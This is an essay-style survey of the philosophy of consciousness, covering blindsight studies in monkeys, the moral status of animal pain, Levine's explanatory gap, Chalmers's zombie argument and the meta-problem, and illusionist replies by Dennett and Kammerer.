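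Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected to Cowey and Stoerig's design because the monkeys might have been conscious of different things in the two tasks. The task with the square had a more complicated rule, so perhaps the monkeys concentrated on the left and failed to notice lights on the right that they would have consciously seen in the simpler task. Allen-Hermanson agrees that the experiment doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it is unlikely because problems with spatial attention usually come from damage to the parietal cortex.

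Yoshida and Isa tested two macaques on both kinds of task in the same session, using identical lights. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes. When they had to choose between two places in the blind field, they were right 94% and 92% of the time. When there might be no light, they looked at the correct place on only 51% and 58% of the trials that had one. Given their success in the first task, they should have managed about 88% and 85%. Yoshida and Isa found no such shortfall for very faint lights in the normal field, so the monkeys' remaining vision was unlike ordinary faint vision.

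*Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* reports, however, that the monkeys took longer to touch the square after a light in the blind field than after an empty screen. They may have been aware that something had happened without seeing it, as some blindsight patients say they are, or the light may have slowed them unconsciously.

*Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* (Sepe, Panormita and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers define blindsight in monkeys by a difference in performance between tasks, because monkeys cannot deny having seen something. The experiments are good evidence that the same damage affects monkeys and people in similar ways. If people consciously see with an intact visual cortex, monkeys probably do too. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the similarity between the species, without which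 Rosenthal's indirect test would be inconclusive.

In 2021, Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues published a study using something close to this kind of strategy, though Rosenthal later said he knew of no other work on animals that considered it. Their monkeys had to look at a target that always appeared on the opposite side of the screen from a cue. When the cue lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to expect the target on the other side and found it faster than without a cue. A 17-millisecond cue drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People showed the same reversal, and said they had seen the long cue but not the short one.

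Gutfreund objects that monkeys might learn from the long cue without being aware of it. He considers it circular to interpret their behaviour using human reports, and concludes that science cannot settle which animals are conscious. That conclusion is too strong, because an argument from similarity is not circular and becomes stronger as researchers find more detailed similarities. It would never convince someone who thinks that an animal could resemble us in every function and still experience nothing, but Dennett denied that this is possible.

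### Robots and language models

Dennett had no objection in principle to a conscious robot. In the 1990s he worked with the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was building Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn through something like a childhood. He predicted that if Cog ever came to hold sustained and well-controlled conversations, which it never did, it would rival the people monitoring it as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling. He expected it to redesign itself so much that having built it would no longer be enough for its makers to understand it. The designers of the imagined talking version of Shakey, by contrast, could make it give whatever answer they liked.

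Language models can converse, but they learn from text in which people describe their own experiences. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) therefore advise against judging AI systems by their behaviour. They look for internal features that theories of consciousness require. One such feature, taken from higher-order theories, is a mechanism that distinguishes reliable perceptual signals from noise. Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) drew on higher-order theories, among others, to study the reports themselves in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. When they prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own processing, the models often produced descriptions of experience. In a Llama model, suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made such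 descriptions more frequent. Berg and colleagues did not conclude that the models are conscious, because the reports could imitate how people talk about themselves.

### What deserves moral concern

For Dennett, to suffer is to have one's hopes, plans and projects blighted, rather than to be in some intrinsically awful state. A creature's capacity to suffer therefore depends on how wide-ranging and discriminating its desires and expectations are. He thought dogs and horses were clever enough to suffer. He also agreed with the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins that people who start by valuing the ability to suffer will end up valuing clever animals. In 1995 he added that if we find no suffering in the lives animals lead, we need not fear that suffering is hidden in their brains.

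Infants pose a problem for this account. A newborn baby has few plans that pain could disrupt, yet most people would say that it suffers during surgery without an anaesthetic. Dennett could answer that the pain disrupts everything else the baby is doing, but then suffering would depend less on sophisticated desires than he claimed.

Illusionists also have to explain why pain matters. Many people think it is bad because of how it feels, but according to illusionists no pain has the felt quality these people have in mind. François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, called this a normative challenge in 2019. He later argued that phenomenal consciousness probably does not have the moral importance people give it, and suggested that ethics might rest on something else, such as desires. On a view like this, it matters that an animal wants its pain to stop, whether or not the pain has qualia. Defenders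 of such a view still have to say which desires count. Someone taking the intentional stance can ascribe a desire to win to a chess computer, but few people think that beating the computer harms it.

In 1989 Carruthers used a higher-order theory to argue that animals' pains are not conscious and therefore do not matter morally, a conclusion he later gave up. Rosenthal rejects this reasoning and says the ethical treatment of animals should not depend on whether their mental states are conscious. He accepts that conscious pain is worse, but argues that an unconscious pain would still disrupt an animal's life and that the animal would want it to end, even if that desire was unconscious too.

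Rosenthal does not say how much worse conscious pain is than unconscious pain. If it is far worse, anyone deciding how much to spend on sparing fish from pain still needs to know whether their pain is conscious. But if most of the harm of pain comes from disruption and frustrated desires, his view of what makes pain bad is close to Dennett's.

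## Does an explanatory gap remain?

Levine would say that neither Dennett nor Rosenthal has explained why pain feels the way it does, even if they can explain why it disrupts an animal's life and why the animal wants it to stop. He did not think this gap refuted materialism. Chalmers went further and argued that experience is something in addition to the physical world.

### Heat and pain

In 1983 Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use their firing as a stand-in for whatever activity in the nervous system turns out to matter for pain.

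People knew heat by its effects before they knew what it was. It feels warm, makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do all this. Levine thought that our ordinary notion of heat includes only this causal role, so once we understand how molecules fill it, nothing about heat is left to explain.

The firing of C-fibres explains part of what we mean by pain. A pin pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which make the person pull away. But we also think of pain as having a certain feel, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to explain why it has that feel rather than another. The connection therefore looks like a brute fact. Levine found the same problem in vision. A complete account of how the eye and brain process light from a ripe apple would not tell us why the apple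 doesn't look the way a cucumber does.

Levine argued that, for a materialist, it would be odd if the link between brain states and experience were a brute fact. Explanations do have to stop somewhere. Physicists measure the gravitational constant without deriving it from a deeper law, and few people think they have therefore failed to explain why things fall. But Levine pointed out that consciousness appears only in highly organised systems, and a materialist expects facts about such systems to follow from facts about their parts.

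The gap also makes it hard to know which other creatures feel pain. Suppose we meet aliens who behave as we do when injured but have a hydraulic nervous system, with valves that open where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, or the opening of valves might count as pain too. If we knew which property of C-fibre firing explained the feeling, we could check whether the opening of valves shared it. Without that knowledge, Levine could not see what evidence would decide between the two possibilities.

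### From a gap in explanation to a gap in reality

Levine built his argument on one by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who had concluded that pain cannot be identical to any brain state because we can imagine pain without C-fibres. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine replied that what we can imagine depends on our ideas, which may not match what is really possible. Physical theories might therefore refer to every feature of experience and still fail to explain some of them.

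Levine used water as an example of a successful explanation. We can conceive of some other substance that looks and behaves like water, but if we keep the rest of chemistry fixed, we can't conceive of H<sub>2</sub>O that fails to behave like water. With pain and the firing of C-fibres, we can conceive of either one without the other. Levine takes our ability to imagine C-fibres firing without pain as a sign that we lack an explanation, not as a discovery that this could happen.

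Chalmers's argument from zombies, which he developed most fully in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), needs more than this. In simplified form, it runs:

1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world even after ideal reflection, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts alone do not guarantee that anyone is conscious.
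4. Materialism says that they do, so materialism is false.

Levine can accept the first step and reject the second. This makes him what Chalmers, in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, calls a "type-B" materialist, someone who accepts a gap between our concepts of the physical and of experience but denies a gap in the world. People could once conceive of water that was not H<sub>2</sub>O, even though such water is impossible, and this might seem to support him. Chalmers answers that they were conceiving of a different substance that resembles water, which is possible. We can't redescribe the zombie in the same way, because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. This shows that pain is an unusual case, but Levine can still ask why we should trust our powers of conception about it.

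Chalmers's conclusion also raises a problem about causation. In the zombie world, a zombie Chalmers writes the same books about consciousness, and physical causes are enough to explain why. If physical causes are also enough in our world, it is hard to see what experience contributes to anything we say about it. Levine considers this problem the main reason for believing that qualia are physical. Chalmers takes seriously some views on which consciousness underlies physical processes and so has effects, but the zombie argument alone does not establish any of them.

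### Is anything left over?

Cottrell points out that the argument also works in reverse. Showing that zombies are inconceivable would undercut the explanatory gap and leave room for a theory like Dennett's. Levine said in 1983 that the only way to escape the problem and remain a materialist was to deny or dissolve the intuition behind it. Dennett tried to do this by arguing that once scientists have explained everything people believe and say about their experience, and everything that experience enables them to do, nothing is left to explain.

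In a 1996 reply to Chalmers, Dennett compared the hard problem to vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special force. He imagined a vitalist who accepts that biologists can explain growth, reproduction and healing, but insists that they have not yet explained life itself. We would now say that this vitalist fails to see that explaining these processes is explaining life. Chalmers responded that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform such functions, and gave up vitalism when they learned that they could. Chalmers already accepts that physical mechanisms can perform every function of the brain. The comparison therefore shows that a sense of mystery can be mistaken, but it does not establish that the sense of mystery about consciousness is mistaken.

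In *Get Real*, Dennett answers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick with another example, a robot that has normal vision except in one region of its visual field, where it behaves like a blindsight patient. If robots have no phenomenal consciousness, the difference between the two regions cannot be a difference in phenomenal consciousness. Someone could object that such a robot could not exist, which Dennett considers implausible, or that its normal vision would make it conscious, which he would happily accept. Dennett also asks why phenomenal properties should matter if we could not tell whether the robot was conscious.

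Levine's example of the aliens suggests that he would say we could not tell. But the question would still matter, because most people would want to know whether the robot could suffer before damaging it, even if the answer made no difference to how well it could see.

Explaining a belief doesn't usually show that the thing it is about doesn't exist. Suppose scientists fully explain why a woman who has stubbed her toe on a sofa believes that there is a sofa in the room and that she is in pain. The explanation of her belief about the sofa will include the sofa. To conclude that nothing about her pain remains to be explained, Dennett must also show that the explanation of her belief about her pain does not include a felt quality.

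This seriously challenges anyone who thinks the quality is nonphysical and has no effects, because such a quality plays no part in making people believe in it. It works less well against Levine. He can say that the quality is one of the brain states that caused the belief, so the explanation includes it, but that we still don't understand why that brain state feels the way it does.

### How do we know our own experience?

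Levine admitted in 1994 that this position has a difficulty of its own. Suppose a cognitive state carries the information that a conscious experience is occurring. To understand how the state gets this information, we would first have to understand how the brain produces the experience. Someone who believes in the explanatory gap says we do not understand that, and so has no account of how people know about their own experience.

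Dennett quoted this argument in *Get Real* and saw a Cartesian Theater in its picture of information about B "flowing" to A. He thought a theory should explain how the interactions of many processes make up a person, rather than begin with an unexplained "I" who has access to things.

The charge about the Cartesian Theater is weak because Levine calls A a state, not a place. A smoke alarm can enter a state that carries information about smoke with nobody inside to receive it, and a brain with no centre could contain many such states. But Dennett is right that a theorist should not explain how the brain has information and then treat the person's having it as a separate event.

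Levine could accept this and state his problem without mentioning an "I". Some brain states carry information about pain, and he wants to know why the pain feels as it does. Dennett would reply that these states carry information about contents and their effects, and that there is no felt quality to explain. Neither can support his position by appealing to what people believe and report, because they agree about that.

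By Dennett's account, Levine recognised that his view now depended on zombies being conceivable, and maintained that they are. Dennett admired how carefully Levine had presented both sides, but felt able to say only that zombies are "ridiculous". He reported that scientists could hardly keep from laughing when he raised the subject, and suggested that Levine try defending zombies to an audience of non-philosophers.

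Laughter is a weak argument against Levine, because he did not claim that zombies exist. A better criticism is that people may think they have conceived of a zombie when they haven't. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, someone could have thought she was imagining a computer printing a counterexample to it. She would have imagined the printout and the excited mathematicians, but not an actual counterexample, because there isn't one. Dennett thought people who imagine zombies make a similar mistake, because they leave out the beliefs that his zimbo has about its own mind.

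But adding these beliefs to the description of a zombie does not produce a contradiction, whereas assuming that Fermat's theorem is false does, once a mathematician works through the proof. A contradiction would follow only if we accepted that having the right beliefs and the right effects is all there is to being conscious. Dennett's argument therefore gives us good reason to be less confident that zombies are conceivable, but it does not show that they are inconceivable.

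### Rosenthal's diagnosis

Rosenthal thinks the gap results from the unnecessary assumption that mental qualities are conscious by their nature. On that assumption, how a quality appears to the person who has it settles what it is. But its appearance doesn't reveal what causes it or what it does. The person can only point to it, so unsurprisingly she can't see why a brain process should produce it.

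If mental qualities can also occur unconsciously, there are other ways to learn about them. Rosenthal cites an experiment in which Diana Raffman showed people pairs of neighbouring colour patches that differed too little for them to notice consciously. When they judged two patches to be the same, they adjusted the colour of a disc to match them. Their settings roughly followed the small changes in wavelength from pair to pair. Rosenthal concludes that conscious colour qualities have unconscious details, which his quality-space theory can describe by what people can tell apart. A critic could accept that people's brains registered these differences but still doubt that the unnoticed part had any felt quality.

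Rosenthal says the theory can explain why a brain state has the quality of red and not green, because its place among other states determines its quality. He also thinks it rules out undetectable inversion, in which apples look to one person the way cucumbers look to everyone else, although she sorts and names colours normally. Human colour space is lopsided, so swapping the qualities would change which colours she could easily tell apart, and tests would reveal the difference.

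He adds that a creature with a symmetrical colour space could not distinguish the colours on one side from those on the other. This seems wrong, because three shades could be equally different from one another and still be distinguishable. But to rule out inversion in people, he needs only the claim that human colour space is asymmetrical.

Quality spaces still do not explain why seeing red feels like anything. Rosenthal himself holds that an unconscious perception has a place in the quality space even though there is nothing it is like to have it. His example is one of Grimes's changing pictures, in which 18% of people missed a prominent change from green to red. He believes that their visual systems registered red while it still seemed to them that they were seeing green. If so, what it was like for them depended on their higher-order awareness and not on the quality space.

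Mandik reads Rosenthal as saying that thoughts alone determine what an experience is like, so there is no further feel to explain. But Levine would say a thought could occur without any feeling, so he would ask why it should produce one.

### Why doesn't a rock become conscious?

Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about a perception make the perception conscious? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to a 1993 paper by Alvin Goldman. Lycan replied that a perception is a mental state and a rock isn't, so only the perception is the sort of thing that can be conscious. This is true, but it doesn't explain what is special about mental states.

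Van Gulick and Gennaro reply that a perception can become part of a larger mental state that includes a higher-order representation, whereas a rock cannot. This answer better suits theorists who think that a conscious state has two parts, but Rosenthal needs a different one because he keeps the perception and the thought separate. He says that the thought does not transfer consciousness to the perception or change it in any other way. Similarly, a celebrity need not change when one more person hears of her. On Rosenthal's view, for a perception to be conscious is simply for its owner to be suitably aware of having it.

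On this view, calling a mental state "conscious" just means that the person is aware of it in the right way. This reply works if the objection is only about what makes a state count as conscious. But people who raise it usually want to know how a thought could give a perception a *feel*, or make it "light up", as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it. If being aware of a rock doesn't give the rock a feel, they see no reason why being aware of a perception should give the perception one.

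Rosenthal answers that learning new concepts can change what experience is like. A wine may taste different after a course in wine tasting, and someone who has studied music may hear the oboes and clarinets as separate for the first time. If new concepts in our higher-order thoughts can alter the feel of an experience, perhaps those thoughts are responsible for the feel in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that these concepts seem to be about wine and music, not about experiences. A student who learns to pick out the oboe has learned something about sounds, so the change in her perception may not involve higher-order thoughts.

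Some higher-order theorists say they wanted to explain only what distinguishes conscious from unconscious states, and that critics are asking for too much. This protects their theory from the rock objection, but it doesn't close the explanatory gap.

### Concepts that hide the connection

A materialist could also accept that there is a gap in our understanding and explain why we should expect one. Carruthers proposed that we have purely recognitional concepts of our own experiences. Someone having a sensation can recognise it as *this* again without thinking about its causes, its effects or what is happening in her brain. She can therefore think that *this* might have occurred without C-fibres, or that her C-fibres might have fired without *this*. If nothing connects her concept of *this* with her concept of C-fibres firing, she will find both thoughts coherent even if *this* is the firing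 of her C-fibres.

On such an account, zombies are conceivable, but this is only a fact about how we think. Carruthers offered this explanation as part of his higher-order theory, but it does not depend on that theory. Materialists who reject higher-order theories have proposed similar explanations.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) gave a general argument against this strategy. He asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves whose concepts lack the special feature that our concepts of experience are supposed to have. If we can, the feature is as hard to explain physically as consciousness. If we can't, zombies have the feature too, and Chalmers thinks it then fails to explain our situation, because we know what our experiences are like and zombies have no such knowledge.

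Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet replied in 2007 that Chalmers's description of our situation assumes we have something zombies lack. We could instead say only that we have concepts of our inner states that we cannot derive from physical concepts, and that we are puzzled as a result. A zombie would be in the same position. This seems a fair reply if we only want to explain the puzzlement. It will not satisfy Chalmers, who thinks we also know something the zombie doesn't.

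### Why do we say there is a problem?

Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why physical processes give rise to experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) takes up the *meta-problem*, which is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. People say that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, or that a robot might behave as they do and feel nothing. These remarks are behaviour, so scientists should be able to explain them as they explain other behaviour. Chalmers asks for an explanation that does not mention consciousness, so that people who disagree about whether felt qualities exist can work on it together.

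The claim that the brain keeps a simplified model of itself does not by itself explain why consciousness seems to resist scientific explanation. A person can represent herself as believing that Canberra is in Australia without being tempted to think that no science could explain her belief. The same example raises a difficulty for Rosenthal. On his theory, a conscious belief and a conscious pain each involve an unconscious thought about a state, yet only the pain seems to create a hard problem. He can answer that pain, unlike belief, has mental qualities. But he says that these qualities are not mysterious, so he still has to explain why being aware of them puzzles us.

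Chalmers combines several ideas to suggest that the brain represents objects as having simple qualities, such as redness, and represents us as directly aware of them. Because these representations include nothing about neurons or computation, we find ourselves aware of red with no sense of how that awareness arose, and we conclude that we are in contact with something simple and nonphysical. A robot designed to keep track of its own perceptions in this way might conclude the same thing.

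Klein and Barron think the core of the puzzle is that subjective experience seems arbitrary, and that scientists will remove this impression by learning which interventions change experience. David Papineau, a materialist, accepts that there is a gap between our concepts, but in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) he denies that it explains why we find consciousness puzzling. Levine argues in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that the key is acquaintance, our direct contact with the contents of experience, but he admits that it is unclear how this contact could provide data for a theory of consciousness. This is close to the difficulty he had admitted to Dennett twenty-five years earlier.

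### An illusion that is hard to doubt

Dennett and other illusionists say that felt qualities only seem to exist, so they have to solve the meta-problem of explaining why people believe in them. Kammerer, another illusionist, thinks they must also explain why this illusion is so much harder than others even to think of as an illusion. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can easily understand that her eyes are deceiving her. But when illusionists say that her pain only seems to have a felt quality, she is likely to find this absurd, because for pain to seem to hurt *is* for it to hurt.

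He argued that existing theories do not explain this. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, for example, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, and this model leads us to believe that we have a ghostly inner awareness. Graziano's theory may explain why we hold this belief, but brains contain many simplified models, and we can usually accept that they are wrong.

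Kammerer proposed in 2016 that we understand our minds through an inborn, largely automatic theory, in which for something to *appear* to a person is for her to have an experience. If she sees a stick in water as bent, she understands the mistake by supposing that her experience is like that of seeing a bent stick. To think that experience itself is only an appearance, she has to suppose that she is having an experience, so the idea seems to contradict itself even if illusionists are right.

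This is an ingenious answer to Strawson's argument against Dennett that any illusion of experience would itself be an experience. Kammerer presented it as speculation, and so far it fits the facts mainly because he designed it to. It would have better support if psychologists found that people in different cultures, from early childhood, use the concept of experience to understand illusions. Strawson could still answer that we understand appearances this way because it is the correct way.

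### Who finds consciousness puzzling?

When Chalmers wrote his paper, he found surprisingly little research on whether ordinary people share philosophers' intuitions about consciousness. Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo had found that people think science will have relatively more trouble explaining features of the mind tied to subjective experience, or to knowledge that only the person herself has. In a 2010 study, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. They concluded that ordinary people do not group seeing red with feeling pain, as philosophers do under the term "phenomenal consciousness". Chalmers replied that "see" often describes just an ability, while "pain" usually suggests a feeling.

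Later experiments have cast more doubt on the claim that the intuition is universal. In 2019 Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir reported further evidence that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. In 2021 Eugen Fischer and Sytsma found that people responded differently to beings physically identical to us when these were called "zombies" rather than "duplicates". The word "zombie" seems to make people think of the mindless creatures of horror films, even when the story says that these zombies are different. This weakens the intuition as evidence, although a philosopher who avoids the word could still find duplicates without consciousness conceivable.

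In 2023 Iris Berent published five experiments on a related puzzle by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room, and argued that she learns something new when she first sees red. Berent found that ordinary people considered an experience transformative when it seemed to belong to the body, and expected it to leave a physical trace. She concluded that the hard problem arises partly from human psychology, but that her results could not show whether consciousness is physical.

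Philosophers disagree too. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 23% that they are possible, and 16% that they are not conceivable. A 2020 follow-up asked whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 62% said or leaned towards yes, against 30% for no. These are considered opinions, often formed after years of argument, so they don't show how many people started with the intuition.

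If the puzzlement turns out to depend on culture or wording, Kammerer will have less reason to trace it to an inborn theory. Levine and Chalmers will also find it harder to claim that anyone who attends to experience will notice the gap. But a person may lack the intuition only because she has never considered the question, so experimenters would need to explain the question clearly without teaching people the answer philosophers expect.

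### What a solution could settle

If scientists could explain every remark people make about the hard problem without mentioning felt qualities, illusionists would have a "debunking" argument that our belief in felt qualities is no evidence that they exist, because we would hold it either way. Chalmers considers this the best kind of argument for illusionism, and has said that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist. He rejects illusionism because he thinks it implies that nobody feels pain, and he is more certain that people feel pain than of any premise in the argument. Dennett thought that pain was real, and would deny that illusionism implies otherwise.

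An explanation that does not mention felt qualities might still describe them under another name. We can explain what a computer does by describing its program, without mentioning the silicon that makes the computer work. For the debunking argument to succeed, illusionists would have to show that nothing in the brain processes behind our reports is similar enough to a felt quality to make our beliefs about such qualities true. Dennett left open a similar question about mental images.

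People who believe in felt qualities have to explain how those qualities are connected with what we say about them. Irvine, who does not think there is a genuine hard problem, presses this point against them. If experience does not influence our reports, their truth would be a remarkable coincidence. If it does, scientists studying how the brain produces the reports should be able to find the process that experience consists in or depends on. Levine could welcome such a discovery, but he would still need to say what further explanation he wanted.

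White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that work on the meta-problem will probably not make the hard problem easier for anyone. This may be too pessimistic, because explaining our puzzlement could change how much we trust it. If scientists could predict that people would find a process inexplicable even after fully understanding it, Levine would have less reason to treat his own sense of a gap as evidence that something remains unexplained.
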